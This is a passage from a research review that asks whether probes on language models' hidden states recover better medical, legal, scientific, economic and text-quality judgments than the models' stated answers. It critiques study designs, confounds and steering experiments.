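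Those figures still depend on the program that checked the answers against a list of phrases. The prompt gave "contact doctor" as an example of an action, but that phrase was not on the list, so an answer that recommended it would have counted as a miss. So would advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is natural wording for advice to a care coordinator. The list also suited some hazards poorly. Twenty-one vignettes were about privacy and 16 about keeping to a prescription, and a sensible reply to a privacy problem need not send anyone to a doctor. When Basu and colleagues refined the program, sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, and the gap they calculated by subtraction fell from 53 points to 25.

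### What the triage probe could have learned

The mixture of sources gives the probe an easy clue. Most hazards come from the vignettes and most benign cases are real messages, so a detector that recognised only the source would do well. Suppose it calls every vignette a hazard and every real message benign. It catches 132 of the 144 hazards and clears 188 of the 256 benign cases:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) = \frac{0.917 + 0.734}{2} \approx 0.83$$

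This detector would be right on 320 of the 400 cases (80%) without judging medical content, which is more accurate than Qwen's answers under the original scoring.

Source alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.982, though. The 144 hazards and 256 benign cases form 36,864 hazard-benign pairs, and the probe ordered roughly 660 of them incorrectly. Even if all those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which both cases were vignettes, the probe would still have ordered about 93% of these pairs correctly. It must therefore have detected some difference between hazardous and benign vignettes.

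The probe may be relying on vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little more than look up each token, and an average over such lightly processed tokens is close to a word count. The AUROC was lowest at layer 3, at 0.954, and at layer 23 it was less than 0.02 higher than at layer 0. Basu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a text baseline. Given these results, a classifier that saw only the words might have come close to the probe's performance, as one did for evidence grades.

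Basu and colleagues instead conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but acts on only part of it. They also say that its hidden states encode whether it will act, because one direction separated the hazards it caught from those it missed with an AUROC of 0.814. But they derived that direction from the same 144 hazards, and with 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, some separation would appear by chance. The direction could also reflect the type of hazard, because a model may catch some types more often than others. The second model they tested, for example, caught none of the ten medication-reconciliation hazards but seven of the nine paediatric emergencies.

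The paper acknowledges that it tested only two models on one task, that the scoring program may have scored the answers too low, and that the real messages contained only twelve hazards. Qwen caught three of them, but twelve hazards are too few to say much about how it would perform in a clinic.

### Pushing the signal into the answer

If a model has internal information about a hazard that its answer misses, strengthening that signal might correct the answer. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. For each, they counted how many of the missed hazards the model then caught, and how many it had caught before but no longer did.

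The first used Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. A user can overwrite the strength of any concept. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to re-express a hidden state as a larger set of features. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen and raised the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards the model caught.

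The remaining two interventions were nearly identical. Both took the difference between the average hidden states of caught and missed hazards and added it to the hidden state of the last token. Activation patching did this at layer 22, and what Basu and colleagues call a truthfulness separator vector did it at layer 23.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
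| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features, either strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
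| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling result seems to come from disturbing the model in general. Switching off the hazard concepts worked best, though it should have made detection worse, and switching off random concepts had a similar effect. Nearly all of the model's concepts were already close to zero, so there was little to steer.

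The autoencoder changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. However, replacing a hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction usually alters at least some of the generated text. An intervention that never took effect would produce the same result.

At high strength, activation patching gave a net gain of 11 detected hazards and the separator vector a net gain of 15, but even the separator vector left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. The comparison also leaves out the 256 benign cases. A change that made Qwen recommend urgent action more readily for every patient would correct many misses and lose few detections, so these gains mean little without the number of new false alarms among the benign cases.

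Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a larger test on medical exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Liu took questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts and tried to correct the wrong attempts by steering the model. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering set-ups improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The same code could steer the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a programming fault is unlikely to explain the failure.

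Liu argues that steering failed because the direction overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer at all. Removing the direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions did not. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so the model could often produce right answers that steering did not recover.

### Detecting wrong answers to medical questions

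Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable but Not Controllable* for four models, using about 21,000 questions from four medical datasets. Three of the models had extra medical training, and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B. The probe read the model's activations at about the point where the model starts to answer, and the researchers counted wrong answers as hallucinations. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

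However, the four datasets differ greatly in difficulty. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got 75% of the questions from MedQA (US licensing exams) wrong, but only 7% of those from the artificial part of PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the dataset. The third column below gives the AUROC, calculated from the published error counts, of a detector that scores each question only by its dataset's error rate. The last two columns give the results for probes that Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested within one exam dataset. MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

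| Model | Probe, all datasets | Dataset alone | Probe within MedMCQA | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, recognising which dataset a question came from would account for nearly all of the main result. Llama 3.1 is the clear exception, since its probe worked well within each exam. Even there, the probe may be detecting only that a question is hard. It reads the activations before the model answers, and these could reflect the question's difficulty without containing the correct answer.

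The comparison with the models' own token probabilities has a similar problem. For PMC-LLaMA, a score based on low token probability had an AUROC of 0.27, which makes the probe's 0.77 look like a bigger improvement than it is. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the score is informative but points the wrong way, and reversing it would give 0.73.

Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by changing activations. They steered the neurons most associated with wrong answers, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the average difference between right and wrong answers. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, none of these did significantly better than the controls, and stronger steering did not help. Some tests on PubMedQA had fewer than 50 wrong answers and could easily have missed an effect, but the larger exam datasets showed no benefit either.

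Asking a model whether an answer is correct may recover as much as probing its hidden states. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, gave four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters MedQA questions, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was medically correct. A probe on the hidden states did no better than the probability the model assigned to "Yes", even though the researchers favoured the probe by reporting the layer that scored best on the test questions. The probe beat two less direct measures, the randomness of the model's token choices and the agreement between repeated answers, by 6 to 11 points of AUROC.

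The probe's performance also depended on the dataset. Its AUROC fell by only about 0.03 on unseen medical specialties and by about 0.10 when Mishra and colleagues rewrote the questions as clinical notes, patients' queries or casual messages. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions.

The gap is much clearer when a developer has trained a model not to answer. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (2025) describes a model tuned to withhold medical information, which scored zero on MedMCQA. Probes on its hidden states recovered 87% of the lost performance. The training explains the model's poor answers, which are therefore weak evidence of what it encodes.

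### Stated risk and token probabilities

A model can report a patient's risk of illness or death by writing a number, such as "30%", or by answering yes or no, in which case researchers estimate the risk from the probabilities of the two answer tokens. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, compared both methods with a classifier trained on hidden states. They turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into sentences and asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. Physicians had established the true diagnoses from the patients' charts.

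The stated percentages and the token probabilities both ranked patients about as well as chance, with average AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50. The token probabilities ranged only from 0.323 to 0.337. The classifier on hidden states did better, with an AUROC of about 0.71 for sepsis using Mistral.

This is a real difference in usefulness, but it is weak evidence that the models had judged the risk internally. Gao and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier directly on the patients' measurements, without a language model, and it performed best of all. The hidden states may just have preserved the numbers in the prompt, and the classifier may have learned from the labels what those numbers meant. Gao and colleagues call the result unsurprising because both of the better methods involved training a classifier.

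Token probabilities usually separate cases better than the probabilities that models state. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024) found this in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, which tested six open models on five medical datasets. The difference was larger for small models and for datasets in which one outcome was rare.

One reason is that models state very few different numbers. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked two models to estimate the risk that each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, without letting the models reason first. The last column gives the share of patients whose estimate was one of the seven most common values.

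| Model | Source of the risk | Distinct values | Share on the top seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | stated number | 55 | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | token probability | 1,375 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | stated number | 37 | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | token probability | 137 | 14.0% |

gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave its most common risk number to 37% of the patients, or nearly 1,200 people. A hospital with a few free beds could not use that number to choose among them.

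Token probabilities lose this advantage when the model reasons before it answers. Jang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b then assigned a probability of at least 0.9998 to one of the two outcomes for every patient. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer token repeated it. The reasoning also tended to cite evidence for only one outcome. Jang and colleagues therefore trained a model to argue for each outcome and then give the answer token without first stating a verdict.

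Another way to get a graded risk from a reasoning model is to sample many answers and count how often it predicts death. With gpt-oss-120b, this outperformed a single stated risk estimate only after about 30 samples per patient, so a stated estimate can be fairly informative even when it is coarse.

### A like-for-like comparison

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, provide the best controlled comparison between a probe and a model's own report of patient risk. They used discharge summaries from 11 groups of cancer patients at one US hospital and asked Qwen3-8B whether each patient would survive the next 90 days. The test set had 5,666 records, and the patient died in 16% of them. The model's report was the probability it gave to the answer that meant death. The probe was trained on 8,126 other records and read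 the final-layer hidden state produced by the same prompt.

The probe had an average AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.858 for the model's own answer. The difference was statistically reliable, but rewording the prompt had a larger effect, raising the answer's AUROC from 0.828 to 0.858. Unlike the probes for evidence grades, this probe also beat a word-count classifier, by 0.025. That comparison somewhat favoured the probe, because it was trained on all 11 cancers and each word-count classifier on only one.

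The model looked much worse when judged only by its yes-or-no answers. Its more probable answer was death for 36% of patients, more than twice the true rate. These answers were right 75.1% of the time, less than the 83.6% from predicting that everyone would survive. Zhan and colleagues then fitted a new threshold for each cancer, which raised accuracy to 86.5% without changing how the model ranked patients. The new thresholds were no better for clinical use, because with them the model predicted death for only 9% of patients and missed many who died. But the gain in accuracy shows that a badly placed threshold can produce poor answers even when the ranking is good.

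The gap between the model's answer and the probe grew when Zhan and colleagues put five similar patients, with their outcomes, before the patient's record. On the development data, the AUROC of the model's answer fell from 0.846 to 0.795, while the probe's fell only from 0.860 to 0.845. The model's answer now depended more on the number of deaths among the examples and less on the patient's own record. The probe could still recover the patient's risk from the hidden state, although a probe trained on these longer prompts could also use the examples and their outcomes. Burns and colleagues similarly found that misleading examples lowered one model's accuracy but not their probe's.

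## What has been found in law and science?

Comparisons between a probe and a stated grade are harder to find outside medicine. Legal researchers have mostly studied hidden states and stated answers separately. In science, language models have scored thousands of papers that conference reviewers also scored, but the main studies of those scores did not use probes. The widest gaps between probes and stated answers come from work on economic statistics and on cause and effect, which used official figures or the answers to constructed puzzles as reference labels, not expert grades.

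### Legal factors in hidden states

Lawyers compare a new dispute with decided cases by looking for patterns of fact that favour one side. The CATO system lists 26 of these patterns, called factors, for US trade-secret cases. For example, the defendant's case is stronger if the plaintiff took no security measures and weaker if the defendant bribed an employee. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested whether probes could detect the factors in the hidden states of three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They had one language model write nearly 8,000 short passages, a second label them and a third settle disagreements.

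For every factor and every model, the best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new passages. But a classifier that counted words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so the result doesn't show that the models encode anything beyond the wording. The passages were also easy by design, because Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if the labelling confirmed the factor it was meant to express. A blind human check matched the labels on 217 of 220 passages. In a real dispute, the parties contest the facts, and several factors usually apply at once.

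Fine legal distinctions had little effect on the test scores. For example, one factor is whether someone could learn the secret by reverse engineering, and another is whether the defendant actually did so. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same sparse-autoencoder feature was the best single predictor of both, with an AUROC of 0.951 for actual reverse engineering. Only about one in thirty of the negative test passages for that factor concerned the possibility of reverse engineering, so a predictor that did not distinguish the two factors could still reach an AUROC of about 0.98. The full probes scored higher, so they must have separated most of these passages from the positive ones, though perhaps by their wording.

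Zhang and Ashley did not ask the models which factors were present, so there are no stated answers to compare with the probe results. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) aims to make legal classification more reliable by using signals from inside language models. This is a related problem, but it involves sorting cases into categories rather than grading them on an ordered scale. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) notes that very little interpretability work covers reasoning outside mathematics.

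### Stated confidence on legal questions

The nearest evidence about what models report on legal questions concerns their confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) compared the correctness of three AI tools' legal conclusions with the tools' stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Its main measure, the rate of wrong conclusions stated with high confidence, was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In one case, Meta AI overlooked that an earlier ruling had been recalled and gave its answer a confidence of 10.

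This measure mixes accuracy with calibration. If a tool always gives a confidence of 9, its confident-error rate equals its overall error rate. That rate falls whenever the tool answers more questions correctly, even though its confidence never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC for the confidence scores would test that distinction directly.

According to *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a study by Dahl and colleagues also found that models often cannot reliably tell when they are hallucinating about the law. Neither result shows that hidden states indicate errors better than the models' own reports do, because testing this would require a probe on the same answers.

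### What a fair legal test would need

To test whether models encode the strength of a legal claim, researchers would need lawyers to grade a set of claims, perhaps from "very weak" to "very strong", and the model to grade the same claims in writing. Court outcomes would be a poor substitute for the lawyers' grades because a strong claim can lose, many disputes settle before a judgment, and a model may remember how a published case ended.

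Lawyers would also disagree about the grades, which limits how well any method can score. Suppose any two lawyers' grades correlate at 0.5. If their disagreements are independent, even a perfect measure of their shared judgement would correlate at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, with one lawyer's grades. Using the average of four lawyers' grades as the reference would raise that limit to about 0.89.

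Disagreement among lawyers could also make a reporting gap appear where none exists. If one lawyer grades all the claims, a probe can learn that lawyer's habits from the training cases, such as a tendency to be harsh on claims without a written contract. The model's stated grade can't reflect habits the model has never seen. To prevent this, researchers could train the probe on some lawyers' grades and test it on others'. They should also report results separately for claims the lawyers agreed on and claims they disagreed on.

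The test would also need a text baseline and pairs of claims in which a small change of wording alters the legal position. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

### Scores for scientific papers

Peer review already provides many expert grades. Major machine-learning conferences ask several researchers to score each submission, usually on a scale from 1 to 10, and many publish the scores. Language models tend to score the same papers too generously. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, asked GPT-5-mini to review 1,441 papers from two conferences. For each possible score, they gave it an example paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers. Even so, the model inflated the scores of papers that people had rated poorly, and it matched people more closely on the better papers.

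*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found a stronger version of the same pattern in open-weight models tested on a much larger collection. When the models read full papers, their average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98. They missed the human score by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on the worst papers, and by about 1 point or less on papers people had rated 7 or higher. Their stated confidence was 8 to 9 out of 10 whether or not their score was close to the human one.

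Models can show better agreement on good papers without judging those papers well. A program that gave every paper an 8 would be off by 6 points on a paper that deserved a 2 and by 1 point on a paper that deserved a 7. To see whether the scores contain any information, researchers have to check whether better papers get higher scores.

In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) measured separately how high a model's scores were and how closely its ranking of papers matched that of human reviewers, using 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Under one set of instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored papers an average of 1.46 points higher than the reviewers did, with a rank correlation of 0.377. They then added guidance from the conference's area chairs, including an instruction to choose the lower score when undecided. The average excess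 fell to 0.20 points, but the rank correlation barely changed, at 0.387. In another prompt, they gave the model past scoring patterns and instructed it to lower its first score, usually by about a point. This cut the excess to 0.05 points, but the rank correlation was lower, at 0.321.

Instructions can correct scores that are too high or too low overall without improving how the model ranks the papers. The rankings are informative, but their agreement with human rankings is weak and varies widely between studies. Akella and colleagues found a rank correlation of at most 0.15 when their models saw only titles, keywords and abstracts. The agreement is weak partly because human scores are inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted.

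Models' scores for journal articles bunch in the same way. British universities grade research on a four-point scale for a national assessment. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores with one department's internal ratings of 58 articles. The two correlated moderately, even when the models saw only the title and abstract, so Langfeldt and colleagues call the models' scores guesses rather than evaluations. They also note that earlier model scores clustered at middle to high values, so a score such as 3.05 means little until it is converted to a rank.

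They also averaged 30 scores per article in each set-up because earlier work had found averages more useful than single scores. A model might give one article a 3 almost every time but sometimes give another a 4. Averaging the model's outputs shows this difference, which a single score can't.

None of this is evidence of hidden knowledge. A model that scores every paper two points too high is misusing the scale, but anyone with a sample of human scores can estimate the excess and subtract it. Showing hidden knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues define it, would require a probe that orders the papers better than the model's outputs do, and none of these researchers fitted one.

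### Economic statistics

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), by economists at the Bank of England, compares probes with written answers, though on facts rather than grades. The economists gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number each model wrote. They also fitted a linear regression to the hidden state of the prompt's last token. For US counties, they trained the regression on some states and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising state averages.

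The table gives rank correlations with the true figures for a selection of statistics, using Llama 3 8B.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | 0.62 | −0.43 |
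| Total assets, US firms | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The model's written answers did as well as the probe on familiar statistics, and the model recalled the exact population of many large counties. For less familiar statistics, it often wrote one of a few common values, and the probe usually did much better. Extended reasoning did not reliably close this gap when Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason before answering. QwQ did much better on the three county statistics that Qwen 2.5 found hardest, but a probe on Qwen 2.5 still beat both models' answers on most statistics. QwQ typically used 1,767 tokens per answer, and Qwen 2.5 used 8.

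The probe had the advantage of labelled examples, but with only 25 of them its rank correlation was already 0.05 higher on average than that of the written answers. Buckmann and colleagues also trained a small neural network only on other statistics, without any true values for the target statistic, and it usually did worse than the written answers. When they added the language model's own written answers for the target statistic to the training data, the network did better, by 0.07 on average.

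This last comparison is the fairest because it uses no true values for the statistic being estimated. It shows that hidden states can help reduce the errors in a model's answers. However, the model may not have had a better estimate for each county than the one it gave. Similar counties have similar hidden states, so a network trained on many noisy answers can average out some of the errors.

For US firms, the probe predicted most statistics about as well when the prompt contained only the firm's name and the year. That prompt did not ask about assets or profits, which also suggests that the probe was not extracting an answer the model had left unstated. More likely, the hidden state held general information about the firm, such as its size and industry, and the regression learned how that information relates to each statistic. For regions, naming the statistic in the prompt did improve the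 predictions, so those hidden states may contain something closer to an estimate.

### Cause and effect

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports the most striking gap outside medicine between what models encode and what they answer. Ding and Zhang asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe on stories that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 items that don't. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. A base version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning showed the same pattern.

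Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the evidence supports but revert to common sense when they reply. The accuracy figures don't fit the claim that they revert to common sense. The common-sense answer is always wrong on these items, so a model that consistently reverted to it would score close to zero rather than 50%. Some models mostly repeated one answer, and two answered "yes" to every question.

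The probe's task may also have been easier. Its training data paired each question with a reversed version, asking whether A causes B and then whether B causes A. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label was partly confounded with the question's format. The gap almost disappeared when they gave Qwen2.5-7B a question close to the one the probe had learned, asking it to choose between two options, one for each direction of cause. The model was then right 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the probe.

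A stricter test separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers and the probe were both right on every item, so there was no gap here either. When Ding and Zhang left two kinds of item out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model's answers stayed perfect. They also fitted a separate probe to each of five wordings of the questions. Each probe worked well on its own wording but averaged only 67.2% accuracy on the others.

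Attempts to change the answers by editing hidden states had mixed results. Moving the hidden state along the causal direction had no detectable effect on Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy. Replacing the whole state near the end of the network with one from a similar common-sense item corrected 57% of the wrong answers. This correction rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because a state so close to the output may already contain the other item's answer.

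### Which studies have all the parts

A direct test of the reporting gap needs expert labels, a probe and a stated grade on the same cases. None of the studies in this table has all three.

| Study | Reference label | Probe | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ashley | machine labels based on expert definitions | yes | no |
| *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* | correctness of legal conclusions | no | yes |
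| Zhu and colleagues | reviewers' scores | no | yes |
| Akella and colleagues | reviewers' scores | no | yes |
| Qin and colleagues | reviewers' scores | no | yes |
| Langfeldt and colleagues | departmental ratings | no | yes |
| Buckmann and colleagues | official and company figures | yes | yes |
| Ding and Zhang | answers fixed by the story | yes | yes |

In medicine, the triage study by Basu and colleagues had all three, but its physicians judged only whether a hazard was present, not how urgent it was. Peer review would be the easiest of these settings to complete. Akella and colleagues already ran open-weight models on full papers, so researchers could repeat the runs, save the hidden states and fit a probe to the reviewers' scores. They would need papers newer than the models' training data, which may include published reviews of older ones. Zhu and colleagues tried to check for this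 by asking the model whether it had seen each paper before, but that relies on the model's own report.

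## Do models that rate texts encode better ratings than they give?

Researchers who build summarisers and chatbots often have a language model grade the output, because human graders are slow and expensive. Work on these LLM judges has compared expert grades, a probe's ratings and the model's own scores for the same texts, a comparison that is missing in law and science. On news summaries, the probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did. The widest gap was on fluency, and most of it arose because the judges graded more harshly than the experts.

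### How a model scores a text

A judge's prompt normally contains a criterion, a rubric describing each level of the scale, the text and a blank for the score. On a coherence rubric, a 5 might mean that a summary's sentences build on one another, and a 1 that they are unrelated fragments. The simplest way to get a score is to have the model write a digit.

The ratings that models write out vary from run to run and are often too coarse to separate two answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate each answer ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The most consistent models gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated pairs of answers from 1 to 5, it gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs and gave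 the higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred in 50.1%.

The token probabilities contain more detail than the most probable digit alone. Researchers can rescale the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" to sum to 1, then compute an expected score by averaging the five digits weighted by these probabilities. Tayebi Arasteh computed the same kind of score from the probes' probabilities, but here the probabilities are the model's own output. If a judge model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 3, the most probable digit is 4 but the expected score is 3.6.

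In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the expected score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Letting the model reason in writing first usually made the expected score less accurate. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that reasoning pushed a model's token probabilities for patient deaths towards 0 or 1.

### Expert ratings of 1,600 summaries

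Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters. They used SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 older systems. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The median of their ratings was the reference. Each model's score was its expected score, rounded to the nearest whole number.

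For the probes, Haldar and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gives its score, and passed it through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Basu and colleagues used in their triage study. For Gemma 3, the autoencoder turned the 5,376 numbers in the hidden state into 16,384 features. Each number in a hidden state tends to respond to many unrelated things, but each feature is more likely to correspond to one recognisable property because nearly all the features are zero for any one text.

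Haldar and colleagues kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries the experts rated 4 or 5, or on those they rated 1 to 3. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion, compared with about 2 to 6 when they shuffled the ratings. They then fitted an ordinal regression, which treats the five ratings as ordered levels, on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. The last column shows each expert's agreement with the median of the other two, averaged over the three.

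| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 | 0.416 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though the differences on relevance are within the margin of error. There was little room for improvement on relevance, because both judges' scores already agreed with the reference better than one expert agreed with the other two. (The judges had a slight advantage here, since a median of three ratings is easier to predict than a median of two.)

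The exception was consistency in Gemma 3, where the judge's own score outperformed the probe by 0.082, more than twice the standard error of the difference. Only 125 of the 1,280 training summaries had low consistency ratings, so the probe had few inconsistent summaries to learn from. A probe's score can therefore understate what a model encodes.

The sparse autoencoder added little to the probes' accuracy. Probes on the full hidden state came within 0.03 of the feature probes in seven of the eight comparisons. The features were also hard to interpret. Of the 140 that Haldar and colleagues selected for Gemma 3, 36 had automatically generated descriptions related to numbers or quantities, and 21 had descriptions related to code or markup. The number features may reflect the digit the judge is about to write rather than an earlier assessment of the summary.

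### Negative agreement on fluency

Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 ordered the summaries by fluency weakly in the right direction but scored them far too low. Their unrounded scores had positive rank correlations with the experts' ratings (a Kendall's tau of 0.251 for Gemma 3 and 0.299 for Qwen 3.5), so Gemma 3's alpha of −0.419 does not mean that it rated the fluent summaries as poor and the poor ones as fluent. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts for only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 for 25%.

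Alpha can be negative even when the judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts. Suppose the experts give nine summaries a 5 and one a 4, while the judge gives the nine a 3 and the other a 2. Alpha is then −0.74, because the judge and the experts never give a summary the same score, whereas two scores drawn at random from the pool often match.

The rubric probably explains much of the harshness. It defined fluent sentences as having no formatting problems or capitalisation errors, but SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, with stray spaces around punctuation. A judge that followed the rubric literally would rarely give a 5. The experts had the same definition but evidently didn't penalise the lower case. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric may have contributed. Restoring the capitals and scoring the summaries again would test this.

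They also point out that crowd workers' ratings had an alpha of −0.39 with the experts' on fluency, so untrained people can fail in the same way. This only weakly supports the rubric explanation, because the crowd's alpha was nearly as low (−0.35) on consistency, where capitalisation is irrelevant. On both criteria, the experts rated nearly every summary highly, while the crowd's ratings were more spread out.

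If the judges applied a stricter standard, their low scores don't show that they withheld a better rating. The probe could learn the experts' more lenient standard from 1,280 of their ratings, but the judge had none. To measure this advantage, Haldar and colleagues fitted an ordinal regression that predicts the same expert ratings from the judge's five output probabilities. Agreement with the experts on fluency rose from −0.419 to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and from −0.106 to 0.392 for Qwen 3.5. Without using the hidden states, the regression closed about 82% of the gap between judge and probe for Gemma 3 and 71% for Qwen 3.5.

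The probes still did better than these fitted outputs, by 0.178 and 0.208, but the way Haldar and colleagues split the data may have helped the probes. The training and test sets contain summaries of the same articles and from the same 16 systems. A probe could learn to identify which system wrote a summary and predict that system's usual rating. On one criterion, the system alone explains 31% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

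The probes could be partly recognising which system wrote a text. Haldar and colleagues argue against this because their probes worked best with features chosen for each criterion, whereas a probe that recognised systems would predict all four criteria about equally well. But a system can write fluently and still get facts wrong, so features that identify the fluent systems would help most on fluency. A classifier that used 13 surface properties, such as length and the share of capital letters, reached an alpha of at most 0.138 on any criterion, so the probes must have used something less superficial, but it could still be a system's style. Testing on systems left out of the training data would show how much the probes depend on recognising systems.

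### Choosing the better of two answers

Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and averaging the two results cancelled any preference for the first or second position. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe on the judges' hidden states matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

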